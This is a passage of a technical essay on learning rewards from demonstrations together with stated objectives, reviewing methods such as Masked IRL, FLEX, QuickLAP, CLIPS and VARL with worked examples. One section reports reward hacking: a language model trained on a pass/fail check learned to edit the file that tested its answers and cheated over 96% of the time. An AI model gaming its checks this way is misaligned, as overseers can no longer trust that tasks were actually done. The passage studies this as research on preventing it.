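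Limits are therefore safer for short rules that the person has thought through, when a violation would be serious and the demonstrators may be careless. Jeon and colleagues make a similar exception for safety-critical systems such as autonomous cars, where designers may need to fix some constraints before learning begins.

Treating the statement as evidence is safer when the statement is a full reward function, which assigns a number to every feature, including those its designer never considered. It is also safer in environments unlike those where the designer tested the reward. But the learner then needs a believable estimate of how often people misstate what they want, and a prior that includes something close to the true reward.

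A learner that uses a hard limit can still check whether the demonstrations are plausible under it. With the stated weights (−1, 0), four detours in a row have a probability of about 1 in 5,000. The car can keep following the statement while it asks the passenger about the school.

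## Objectives stated in ordinary language

Suppose the passenger answers, "Careful near the school." Before the car can combine this sentence with the recorded trips, something has to turn it into a reward, a constraint or a hint. The sentence might mean that w₂ is at most 0, that the car must stay out of the school street, or only that the school belongs on the list of features. It might also mean that the car should slow down, but neither of the town's features measures speed. The size of any penalty is also unclear, since "careful" is as consistent with 2 turns as with 50.

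Recent systems mostly leave this translation to a language model, so its mistakes become mistakes in the stated objective.

### Words choose the features, demonstrations set the weights

One modest way to translate a stated objective into a reward is to use the words only to identify what matters. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) tries this with a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. If a demonstrator guides the arm in a curve around the laptop, the aim may be to protect the laptop, to stay near the person or just to move in curves. Adding the instruction "Stay away from the laptop" removes most of that ambiguity.

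The arm's state consists of 19 numbers, which describe where everything is. The method works as follows.

1. The language model GPT-4o reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant.
2. A neural network takes the state and the instruction and produces a reward. Training adjusts it to make the demonstrations probable under the noisily rational model.
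3. During training, the program also adds random noise to the irrelevant numbers, one at a time, and penalises any change in the reward.

The network therefore minimises

−Σ log P(demonstration | reward) + λ × (average change in reward when irrelevant numbers change).

For a linear reward, noise between 0 and 1 in feature j changes the reward by |wⱼ|/2 on average, so the method penalises large weights on irrelevant features without forbidding them. Suppose the language model is given only "as fast as possible" and wrongly marks the school street as irrelevant, while the driver takes the detour on 73% of trips. With a reward of −1 per turn and no discounting, lowering w₂ from 0 initially raises the log-probability of an average trip by 0.61 per unit. If the masking penalty is more than 0.61 per unit, the learner keeps w₂ at 0. If the penalty is 0.2 per unit, w₂ settles at about −2.1, part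 of the way to the driver's true weight of −3.

Hwang and colleagues compared this with deleting the irrelevant numbers and with LC-RL, an earlier method that gives the network the instruction but no masks. Simulated people liked, disliked or ignored each of five features, which gives 242 possible preferences. The researchers measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two paths. Masked IRL generalised well from as few as five demonstrations per preference, while LC-RL needed up to 4.7 times as many to match it. Deletion worked when the researchers supplied correct masks but did poorly with GPT-4o's masks, probably because the network could not recover information that those masks had wrongly removed.

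#### When the instruction is vague

The researchers then shortened the instructions to phrases like "Stay away" or "Table". Another language model, GPT-5, received the phrase, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and suggested a full instruction that would explain why the paths differed. If the demonstrator had made a detour around the table, "Stay away" could become "Stay away from the table". In a test with six preferences, each about one object, the suggestions included the correct instruction 76.4% of the time.

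With clarified instructions, 71% of the numbers GPT-4o marked as relevant were relevant, up from 53% with vague ones. The share of relevant numbers it marked fell slightly, from 91% to 88%. On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a 21.4% higher win rate than LC-RL with vague ones. That figure overstates the benefit of clarification because the comparison also changes the learning method. The researchers also trained on the most accurate of five rounds of suggestions, which a user who doesn't know the right answers could not identify.

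Clarification can also make a demonstrator's mistake count twice, once in the demonstration and once in the instruction. For example, if a demonstrator trying to avoid the laptop also moves away from the table by accident, GPT-5 may mention the table in the clarified instruction.

In a test on a real robot arm, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The learned rewards were then used to choose the best of a set of recorded paths. With GPT-4o's masks, the chosen paths' shortfall from the best available was 44.8% smaller than LC-RL's, and with correct masks it was 59.4% smaller. The experts were acting out preferences the researchers had assigned.

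#### Editing the list of features

Masked IRL can ignore parts of the state but cannot add missing features. Armstrong's rocket agent had the same problem when it had to guess that pilots dislike sharp changes of speed. A successor from the same laboratory, *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), introduces FLEX, which lets the user point out the missing feature. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds a feature for distance from the laptop, broadens it to distance from all electronics, and drops features that no longer matter, such as distance from a bowl. Maximum entropy IRL then fits the feature weights to demonstrations.

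On seven grid tasks, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and asking GPT-4o to write the whole new list in one step scored between 0.64 and 0.99. With a simulated arm and five corrections in a row, FLEX stayed accurate while the alternatives got worse because their lists filled with irrelevant features.

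Twelve people also typed corrections for assigned preferences while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher on task performance and on understanding what they meant than the method that only adds features. When the researchers later combined these corrections with experts' demonstrations on a physical arm, FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

FLEX is designed to take no information about weights from the user's words, so it ignores "even further" in "Stay even further away from the laptop". It also relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but not for unusual ones.

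*GIFT* (2026) has a language model infer the demonstrator's intent from the demonstrations, including some on a real robot arm. The inferred intent helped the robot choose suitable behaviour with objects it had not seen, but it cannot correct errors in the demonstrations because it is derived from them.

#### Letting words change the weights

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use words to estimate the weights as well. Their users correct a robot while it works, for example by turning a simulated car's steering wheel and saying "Stay away from the cones!" A language model picks out the relevant features, suggests a change μ in each weight, and rates its own confidence, which sets a variance σ_L². Let Δ be the amount by which the correction changed a feature's total, and σ² the prior variance of its weight. Under this model, the most probable change in the weight is

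(Δ + μ/σ_L²) / (1/σ² + 1/σ_L²).

Suppose a swerve takes the car 1 unit further from both some cones and a puddle. If the user says nothing and σ² = 1, both weights rise by 1. If the user mentions only the cones, the prior variance for the puddle drops to, say, 0.01, and its weight rises by just 0.01. A confident suggestion for the cones, with μ = 2 and σ_L² = 0.25, raises their weight by 1.8. A vague "Stay away!" might make both features relevant with μ = 1 and σ_L² = 4, and both weights then rise by 1, as they would have from the swerve alone.

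In simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, QuickLAP reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with physical corrections alone and with simpler ways of adding language. Participants in two user studies found it easier to understand and preferred the behaviour it learned. However, the result depends on the language model's confidence, so a confident misreading changes the weights as much as a correct reading.

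### Inferring a goal from an instruction and actions

People often leave an instruction incomplete because they expect their actions to supply the rest. If there are three red keys in a room, "Can you pass me the red key?" is ambiguous on paper but may be obvious from where the speaker is heading. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, model the speaker as someone who has planned for both people. In their method, CLIPS, the speaker

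1. has a goal and makes a joint plan for reaching it,
2. carries out their own part noisily rationally, and
3. sometimes puts a few important actions from the plan into a sentence.

A language model estimates how likely the speaker's actual words are, given those planned actions. The assistant then calculates

P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan).

The assistant leaves its own actions out of this calculation. Otherwise, if it had been standing still, it would take that as evidence that the speaker's plan did not require help. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over the goals that remain plausible.

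The researchers wrote 30 puzzles in which a player must collect one of four gems from behind coloured doors, and 25 household problems such as setting a table. The average probabilities given to the true goal are below.

| Source of the judgement | Puzzles | Household problems |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| The same model with words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| The same model with actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
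| GPT-4V, a language model from 2023 that also reads images | 0.29 | – |
| Human raters | 0.67 | – |

For the human comparison, 100 Americans each judged 15 of the puzzles. They chose the gems the player probably wanted and said how the assistant should help. CLIPS's answers correlated with the average human answers at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for help. The median rater's answers correlated with that average at 0.85 and 0.87, so CLIPS was closer to the consensus than the typical rater.

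This is good evidence that CLIPS interprets such instructions as people do, but the raters were watching scripted players whose goals, movements and words the researchers had chosen. The assistant also had a complete list of the possible goals. CLIPS infers the goal of a single task, not lasting preferences.

CLIPS sometimes does more than the speaker asked for. In one puzzle, the speaker asks for a red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS fetches both. Assistants that followed the words literally took about 1.5 times as long to achieve the speaker's goal. Fetching both keys would be a mistake if the speaker had deliberately asked for only one.

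### Rules and checks for language models

A language model can read an instruction directly, but training may still teach it to do something else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, prompted a model to "correct the buggy code and not rewrite everything from scratch". They then trained it with a reward for passing tests, regardless of whether it followed the instruction, and it learned to rewrite everything from scratch.

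Their solution, VARL, learns the missing preference from 22,000 bug fixes written by people, who usually change as little as possible. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish human solutions from the model's. If D is the probability it gives that a solution came from a human, the reward is

R = (1 if the solution passes the tests, otherwise 0) × D.

The tests are an objective stated as a program, and the demonstrations supply what the tests leave out. The reward multiplies the test score by a score for how human the fix looks, so a fix that looks human but fails the tests scores 0. If the two scores were added instead, that fix could still score almost 1.

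VARL raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the tests alone, while keeping edits close to human size. In a story-writing task, a language model judge's preference between two stories replaced the tests. VARL's stories won 22% of comparisons with human stories, up from 2%. Stories produced by training on the judge's preferences alone won slightly more often, but over half of them had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories.

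#### When the check itself is wrong

In a third task, the model had to solve arithmetic problems but could also edit the file that tested its answers. Training on this flawed check taught it to cheat. It still cheated more than 96% of the time when the researchers first trained it on demonstrations and then penalised it for drifting away from them. The demonstrations came from another language model, o4-mini, and one in ten showed cheating. With VARL, the model cheated about 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

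The product matters here because a cheating solution passes the check. A sum would still give it a reward of at least 1, while the product falls towards 0 once the discriminator recognises cheating as typical of the model. But a perfect discriminator would only bring the model's rate of cheating to that of the demonstrations. The observed 1% is better than this theory predicts and may not hold elsewhere.

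The designer also has to choose the discriminator's input. When the input was whole stories, the discriminator relied heavily on their length and training became unstable, so the researchers used summaries of plot, style and tone instead. Choosing which properties to summarize is another way of stating what matters, much like choosing features for a robot.

Demonstrations alone can produce a useful reward when answers are easy to check. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares training methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One model answered 89.0% of problems correctly when trained with a checker, 85.8% with a reward learned from demonstrations, and 70.1% with direct imitation. The checker therefore added about three percentage points over the learned reward. A stated check is likely to add more where demonstrations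 rarely reveal why an answer is right, as in bug fixing, where the discriminator alone did not improve accuracy.

For tasks without a simple check, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model judge each answer against written checklists and uses the resulting score as the reward. That method does not learn a reward from demonstrations. A designer could use a checklist score in place of VARL's tests, but the limit would then be only as reliable as the language model's judgments.

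### Learning the rules from examples of text

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, propose to infer both a task reward and safety rules from good and bad examples of text. A good example might give the capital of France, and a bad one might give the wrong city and insult the user. The framework looks for a reward R and costs Cₖ that

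maximise Σ_good log P(text | R) − Σ_bad log P(text | R − Σₖ αₖCₖ) − λ Σₖ (average total of Cₖ − Hₖ)².

Here αₖ is the weight of each cost and Hₖ is its budget. The second term pushes the learner to make bad examples improbable, which it can do by giving them high costs. Because the last term is squared, it penalises a total below the budget as much as one equally far above it. The proposal also allows for a function that turns a written rule, such as "Do not reveal private data", into a cost.

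Chua and colleagues' experiment tested little of this. An agent crossed a 5-by-5 grid and read its position as a sentence, "You are in room (x, y)". The researchers fixed the reward at 1 for reaching the goal, so the agent did not have to infer it. In the basic version, the learned constraint was a table with one number for each cell and action, fitted to generated paths that did or did not enter a danger zone. The experiment used no written rule and no dialogue. It also did not compare the method with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training language models on people's judgements, although the researchers list better robustness than RLHF among their contributions.

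After 100 rounds of training, the researchers added another danger zone and generated new examples to match. These are the results after the change.

| Agent | Reached the goal safely | Violations per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Table, learned constraint | 23% | 1.52 |
| Table, no constraint | 19% | 2.59 |
| Table, hand-written constraint | 21% | 1.86 |
| DistilBERT, learned constraint | 20% | 0 |
| DistilBERT, hand-written constraint | 90% | 0.04 |

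With DistilBERT, a small language model, the agent committed no violations but succeeded only 20% of the time. An agent that never left its starting cell would also commit no violations. The reported spread over ten trials matches what we would see if two trials always succeeded and eight always failed. The hand-written constraint did far better, with almost no violations. These results are evidence that a learner can pick up known danger zones from labelled paths, but not that it can learn rules of conduct from text.

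Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest applying stated rules before learning a reward, by removing demonstrations that break them. Their paper is a proposal with a toy illustration. In the town, such a filter would remove every trip past the school, so a driver who took the detour 73% of the time would appear to always take it. The recordings would then set no upper limit on the school penalty.

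### Two kinds of behaviour and no statement

Methods that combine demonstrations with comparisons look similar but have no stated objective. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment*, fit one reward to both kinds of data instead of using them in separate stages. The preprint, *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024), gives the objective as

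maximise w × (fit of the best policy for R to the demonstrations) + (fit of R to the comparisons),

where w sets the balance. With w = 0, this becomes ordinary reward learning from comparisons. Li and colleagues report large improvements on language models and simulated robots, especially when one kind of data is much scarcer than the other.

Everything in R can change to fit the data. If a company wants its model never to reveal private data, this method will learn the rule only if the demonstrators followed it or the people comparing answers rewarded it. To state the rule, the company would have to add a fixed term or a constraint.

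### Which statements remain limits

The methods that do start from a statement differ in whether later data can overrule it.

| Method | What the statement determines | Whether behaviour can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Masked IRL | Which parts of the state should not affect the reward | Yes, if the demonstrations outweigh the penalty |
| FLEX | Which features can have a weight | No, only another correction changes the list |
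| QuickLAP | A likely change in each weight | Yes, through physical corrections |
| CLIPS | Which plans are likely | Yes, through the speaker's actions |
| VARL | Which outputs earn no reward | No, a failed test always gives 0 |

VARL's limit applies only to the reward, so a trained model may still produce code that fails. To enforce the limit on the model's behaviour, a designer would have to rerun the tests when the model is in use and reject any code that fails.

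FLEX has a different weakness because it limits learning to the language model's translation of what the user said. If the model drops a feature that matters, no demonstration can bring it back. A firm limit is therefore safest when the person can inspect the translation before learning begins. A passenger can read a list of features and notice that "school street" is missing, but would find it much harder to check a neural network that took "Careful near the school" as an input.

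## What demonstrations leave undetermined

A passenger can check that a list of features is complete, but the weights still have to come from demonstrations, which may not contain enough information to determine them. Armstrong predicted two problems, coincidences and variables that never change, and both arise on trips to the airport. Entropy and atmospheric CO₂ rise during every successful trip, so a learner might conclude that drivers want more of both. If no recorded driver has a fatal crash, or slows down to avoid one, the recordings do not show that passengers should stay alive.

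### Side effects and constants

Maximum entropy IRL handles entropy better than Armstrong feared. As Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it adjusts each weight in proportion to

(demonstrators' average total for the feature) − (model's average total for it).

IRL compares successful trips with the trips the driver could have taken instead. If entropy rises by the same amount on every trip the car could take, the difference is zero and the weight on entropy stays at its starting value. A learner would make Armstrong's mistake if it looked only for what successful trips have in common.

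CO₂ is a harder case because emissions depend on the route. A driver who goes around the school emits more than one who drives past it. If the learner's features don't include the school, the learner may explain the detour by inferring that the driver prefers higher emissions.

In all the rocket pilots' recordings, the passenger stays alive and the dice stay in the windshield. In the first *Goal completion* post, Armstrong asked whether an AI could tell that the passenger's life matters enormously and the dice don't matter at all.

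A learner that uses the stated reward can tell which outcomes the pilots gave up time to avoid. From 36 squares away, accelerations of ±3 would dock the rocket in 7 turns but kill the passenger. The pilots take 12 turns instead, so the penalty for killing the passenger must be worth at least five turns. Flying past the station would have destroyed the dice, but it would not have saved any time, so the intact dice are no evidence that anyone cares about them.

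The true penalty for accelerating by ±3 is 1000. Even on a trip of almost 250,000 squares, the longest Armstrong allows, accelerating by ±3 would save only about 420 turns, so his pilots' trips can show at most that the penalty is at least about 420. If the rocket could not accelerate by ±3, the trips would give no bound. People reveal a preference only when they could have gained something by acting against it, which is also why the vase robot learned nothing from a vase far from Alice's path.

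### Rewards that predict the same behaviour

Economists have the same difficulty in dynamic discrete choice, which infers people's preferences from sequences of decisions. Rawat and Rust explain it by counting. A reward function has one number for each action in each state, but the probabilities of the actions in a state must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies one number fewer per state. The missing number is the ν in the family of rewards that fit a noisy policy. Changing ν for one street is like adding reward when the car enters it and subtracting the same amount when the car leaves, or the reverse.

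Setting ν to zero everywhere leaves log π(a|s), the logarithm of the observed choice probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that this is always a valid reward, although it requires no inference about preferences. Suppose the driver in the six-block town has weights of −1 per turn and −3 for the school street, and takes the detour on 73% of trips. The logarithmic reward is −0.31 for setting off on the detour and −1.31 for setting off towards the school. It is zero for every later move because the driver never turns back.

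Now suppose heavy traffic makes each attempt to leave a top-row block succeed only half the time. The detour then takes seven turns on average. Without discounting, the average totals are as follows.

| Reward | Conditions | Detour | School route |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | Normal | −4 | −5 |
| log π | Normal | −0.31 | −1.31 |
| True reward | Heavy traffic | −7 | −5 |
| log π | Heavy traffic | −0.31 | −1.31 |

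On a normal day, both rewards give the detour a value exactly 1 higher than the route past the school. The same paper proves that, within one environment, every reward in the family gives the same difference in value between any two policies. A designer who only wants to compare plans in that environment can therefore use any of them. But in heavy traffic the driver would rather pass the school, while the logarithmic reward still gives the detour a higher value.

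More demonstrations don't remove the ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for linear rewards the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Their measure scales the error in each direction of weight space by how sharply the fit to the data changes in that direction. Errors in directions that don't affect the fit count as zero, so the guarantee can hold even when the weight on the passenger's life is completely wrong.

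### What the stated objective adds

Economists usually determine ν by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state, called an anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, in which Lee and colleagues set the value of quitting at zero so that they could separate enjoyment of the current episode from anticipation of the next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that knowing an average of the rewards over the actions in each state is enough. In medicine, records of how patients fare under standard care could provide this average.

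A stated objective can also fix reward values that demonstrations leave undetermined. Suppose the passenger correctly says that each turn has a reward of −1 and that ordinary streets add no other penalty. The detour is then worth −4. The driver takes it 73% of the time, so it must be worth 1 more than the school route, which is therefore worth −5. Time accounts for −2 of that, and the school penalty accounts for the remaining −3. This rules out the logarithmic reward, which assigns no penalty to most turns.

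But if the top row is steep and the driver dislikes it by 0.5 per block, the detour is worth −5.5 and the school penalty is 4.5. A learner that trusts the passenger still infers a penalty of 3 and predicts every recorded choice correctly. Rawat and Rust warn economists that a model with a wrong anchor can fit the data perfectly and still make wrong predictions for new conditions.

The calculation above also assumed that the driver's consistency, measured by β, was known. β multiplies all the weights. Suppose each turn emits one unit of CO₂, and nothing a driver can do in this town would kill the passenger. When two ordinary routes differ by one turn, the driver takes the shorter one 73% of the time. These rewards predict the recorded choices equally well.

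| Turn | School street | CO₂ | Passenger's death | β | Agrees with "each turn costs 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 0 | −1000 | 1 | Yes |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| −2 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| −2 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | Yes |

The statement rules out the third row by fixing the scale, and it also rules out the fourth. The last row remains because a more consistent driver who likes CO₂ would make the same choices. If the passenger added that CO₂ doesn't matter for its own sake, that row would be ruled out too. The first two rows would remain, since neither the statement nor the trips give any information about death.

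### Learning from bad examples

Armstrong's remedy for spurious preferences was to include recordings of bad trips. CO₂ rises on those trips too, so the learner can infer that rising CO₂ isn't what makes a trip good. It is hard to decide how bad these examples are. A driver who makes a dangerous mistake is not trying to kill the passengers, so a learner should not treat the trip as the worst one possible.

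The second *Goal completion* post suggests a way to interpret examples of bad actions. People warn against actions that someone is likely to choose and that do far more harm than the other likely choices. They don't warn against driving at 79.99 km/h instead of 80, or against crashing into the White House to start a nuclear war. Armstrong's agent would look for features that separate the pilots' actions from the bad examples and from its own incorrect actions. If the agent would have avoided the bad actions anyway, it learns little about this environment from the examples, but it should remember them for other environments.

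A method for learning from failures appeared in the same year. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (2016) extends maximum entropy IRL. The policy still has to match the feature totals of the successful demonstrations. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains, the method adds a term to the objective,

Σₖ wₖzₖ,

where zₖ is the difference between the policy's total for feature k and the total in the failed demonstrations, and wₖ is a separate weight. The term favours policies unlike the failures. If good and bad trips emit the same amount of CO₂, its zₖ is zero and the failures give it no weight. The method requires someone to label each demonstration as a success or a failure, and it assumes a linear reward with known features, according to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning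 from Observations* (2019).

A label on a whole trip doesn't show which part was bad, since a driver may obey every rule for twenty minutes and then run a red light. The dissertation *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) criticises methods that treat every step of a failed demonstration as equally bad. Its method, CHALIDE, looks for the point where a failed demonstration departs from successful strategies and discourages only what happens there. *TW-CRL* (2025) instead learns a reward from the timing of events in successful and failed demonstrations.

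In *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025) train a policy to stay close to expert behaviour and away from undesirable behaviour. They prove that when the expert data outweigh the undesirable data, the training problem is convex and so has no misleading local optima. Their method consistently beat earlier ones on standard imitation benchmarks. But it learns a policy rather than a reward, so a designer would still need a reward to combine with a stated objective.

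Bad demonstrations cannot distinguish between two features that always change together. If every trip emits one unit of CO₂ per turn, a driver who gets lost takes more time and emits more CO₂, but in the same ratio as everyone else.

### Changing the environment

Demonstrations in an electric car would distinguish between these rewards. Armstrong thought the best evidence about preferences that stay the same would come from very different environments. People could choose these environments themselves, let the AI choose them, or imagine them. Only imagined trips are acceptable for studying preferences about fatal crashes.

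Each choice gives information about how the driver weighs the differences in features between the available options. In the petrol car, an extra turn always comes with an extra unit of CO₂, so the driver's choices reveal only the combined weight of turns and CO₂. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves more generally that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if the possible trips there do not differ in every direction that matters. Experiments in 200 randomly generated environments confirmed that the ambiguity depends on the layout.

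Rawat and Rust cite a stronger result that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021. If the same person acts in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects, their behaviour determines the reward up to a single added constant. The theorems on repeated tasks give a similar result by changing the stated reward instead of the environment.

Different demonstrators can also provide variety, even if none of them is very good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* keeps every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result by no more than a declared amount ε. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set. It is certain to shrink if

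ε < α/m,

where α is the share of time the newcomer spends on state-action pairs that nobody had visited before, and m is the number of pairs already visited. Rewards here are scaled to sum to 1. The reward that gives every pair the same value always stays in the set, which is one reason to add a stated objective.

One test of this used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator was a program that knew how to use only one portal. Under the inferred reward, the truly best policy fell short of the optimum by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. With maximum entropy IRL on the pooled recordings, the shortfall barely shrank, from 0.564 to 0.550, because almost all the programs behaved badly at any given portal.

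In a second test, five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools. A language model trained on their answers ranked the correct answer above a near miss 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than the 50% a constant reward would score. Both tests gave the learner an upper limit on each demonstrator's shortfall, which a designer may not know in practice.

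### Asking for the missing demonstrations

Armstrong expected that asking people about candidate features would work for simple ones, such as whether a heart is beating, but not for health or well-being. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) combines questions with new demonstrations, so people can show what they find hard to describe.

Suppose someone guides a robot arm carrying coffee past a laptop, sometimes closely and sometimes not. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The researchers give each feature its own attention level βᵢ:

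P(path) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(path)),

where θᵢ is the feature's true weight. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the path, so a lack of attention and a lack of interest look the same.

Their method, called ASQ, works as follows.

1. Measure how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. Compare this with simulated demonstrators, some of whom pursue the feature and some of whom ignore it.
3. Find the set of neglected features that best explains the variation, using a language model to exclude features that are irrelevant to the task.
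4. Tell the person which features are uncertain and ask for demonstrations that focus on them.
5. Fit one set of weights to all the demonstrations, with different attention levels for the first and the targeted ones.

The last step matters because a person who concentrates on the laptop may let the cup tilt. If the learner pooled all the demonstrations, it would treat the tilting as evidence that spills don't matter. ASQ therefore assumes that the person paid little attention to the laptop and close attention to everything else in the first demonstrations, and the reverse in the targeted ones.

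The researchers simulated an arm with four relevant features: distance from the laptop, distance from a person, height above the table and the angle of the cup. Simulated people gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five targeted ones. ASQ recovered the reward faster than a method that asked about random features, and did nearly as well as a version that knew which features had been neglected. When only height had been neglected, the inferred reward was already good before any request, because paths that were good on the other features were often low as well. The simulated people followed the attention model exactly, which favours ASQ.

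#### The user study

Twelve people then guided a real arm. The researchers told them all four objectives at the start. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions: the robot only asked for one, showed the path it would currently take, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers added these to a fixed set of initial demonstrations and measured how much the learned reward improved, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards.

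| Request | Change in reward | Workload score | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Robot shows its path | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The advantage in reward was statistically significant but small. The differences in workload and preference were not significant, although the researchers had predicted both.

Most of the gain seems to come from the separate attention levels. Without them, demonstrations from people who had heard the feature named changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When all three conditions used the separate levels, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. However, only the third condition justifies assuming that people were attending to the named feature. In the second, people often guessed wrong about what the robot had failed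 to understand.

The request was also ambiguous. When the robot expressed uncertainty about the distance to an object, some people took this as a request to show a safe working distance, and others moved as far away as they could. When the robot named distance from a person, the standard deviation across participants rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099. The researchers always supplied the correct feature name, so the study tested how people respond to a request but not whether the robot can choose the right request.

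ASQ looks for features that vary a lot, so it is unsuitable for Armstrong's constants. The rocket's dice never move, so a learner could mistake them for something the pilots carefully protect. If simulated pilots who ignored the dice never lost them either, the lack of variation would not be evidence that the real pilots care about them. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations. If the feature is the passenger's life, a yes would be more useful than any demonstration people could safely record.

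### How many preferences to infer

When many rewards fit the demonstrations, a learner needs a way to choose among them. A common way is to prefer sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* does this explicitly, as does Ng and Russell's early algorithm. Rawat and Rust cite a 2007 proof by Ramachandran and Amir that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a prior concentrated near zero.

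Armstrong wanted the inferred reward to be about as complex as human preferences, and would rather it contained too much than too little. He argued that people will probably remember to mention the biases they most want an AI to avoid, but are likely to forget some preference they would badly miss.

His later post, *Goal completion: noise, errors, bias, prejudice, preference and complexity*, describes a pilot who approaches the station and slows by 1 twice, when slowing by 2 once would have been enough. The pilot may dislike sharp braking, or may have tried to brake sharply and got too weak a response from the controls, which happens 5% of the time. The first explanation makes the recording 19 times as probable (0.95/0.05), but a strong enough preference for simple rewards would still lead to the second. After two such trips the ratio is 361. Armstrong suggests not penalising extra features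 until their number exceeds a reasonable limit. He adds that only relevant features should count, which excludes a pilot's love of chocolate because it doesn't affect how the rocket flies.

A complex reward function can overfit the demonstrations. If its complexity is not limited, a learner can return log π, the log of the demonstrator's policy, which reproduces every recorded habit and gives the wrong answer in heavy traffic.

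A stated objective makes sparsity less risky because the learner can apply the preference for sparsity to only the unstated part of the reward. In the town, the sparsest reward that explains a driver who always takes the detour penalizes only the school street, so a car that used this reward would have no reason to hurry. If the weight on time is fixed at −1, the learner can keep the other weights small without losing the objective of saving time. It can then test whether each extra feature improves predictions in an environment it did not use for fitting. A sparse learner will still give the passenger's life a weight of zero if there is no evidence in the statement or the recordings that it should do otherwise.

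## Mistakes, habits and biases in the demonstrations

Armstrong's rocket pilots fly perfectly, so every turn they spend has a purpose. Real pilots have habits, and a stated objective makes a habit easier to mistake for a preference. For example, the pilots spend ten turns on a paper checklist that the agent could finish in one. If each turn lowers the reward by 1 and the pilots never err, they must have gained something from the nine extra turns, so the agent infers a penalty of at least 9 for leaving sooner. That is more than thirteen times the smallest discomfort penalty that fits the 36-square trip. Without a stated objective, the agent could also suppose that the pilots were in no hurry, but a fixed penalty per turn rules that out. With constraint inference, the agent would instead infer a ban on moving for the first ten turns.

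The commenter who raised the checklist under the first *Goal completion* post also imagined a pilot who, by chance, loses a turn picking his nose whenever some condition holds. An agent that copied this coincidence would wait 11 turns each time the condition held.

Skilled people can also be slow because of their equipment. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes robot operators whose controls or obstructed view make them work in slow, separate steps. IRL then infers a reward that reflects the same limits. The paper's method, LfCD-GRIP, instead rewards getting closer to the goal, and found more efficient solutions than imitation or IRL. In goal completion, this method could discard too much of the demonstrations, because the rocket pilots' gentle acceleration also looks like slowness.

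### Armstrong's tests for mistakes

Armstrong's later post on noise and bias separates six things that can look alike in a recording.

| Term | Armstrong's meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The chosen action does not produce the right output | The pilot asks for −2 and the rocket changes speed by −1 |
| Error | The person selects the wrong action | The pilot enters +1 but meant −1 |
| Bias | The person follows the wrong plan | The pilot plans as if the controls never failed |
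| Prejudice | A preference the person would reject if they noticed it | The pilot flies faster when Wagner is playing |
| Known prejudice | A prejudice the person knows about but can't correct | The pilot avoids Wagner for that reason |
| Preference | Left undefined | The pilot dislikes sharp braking |

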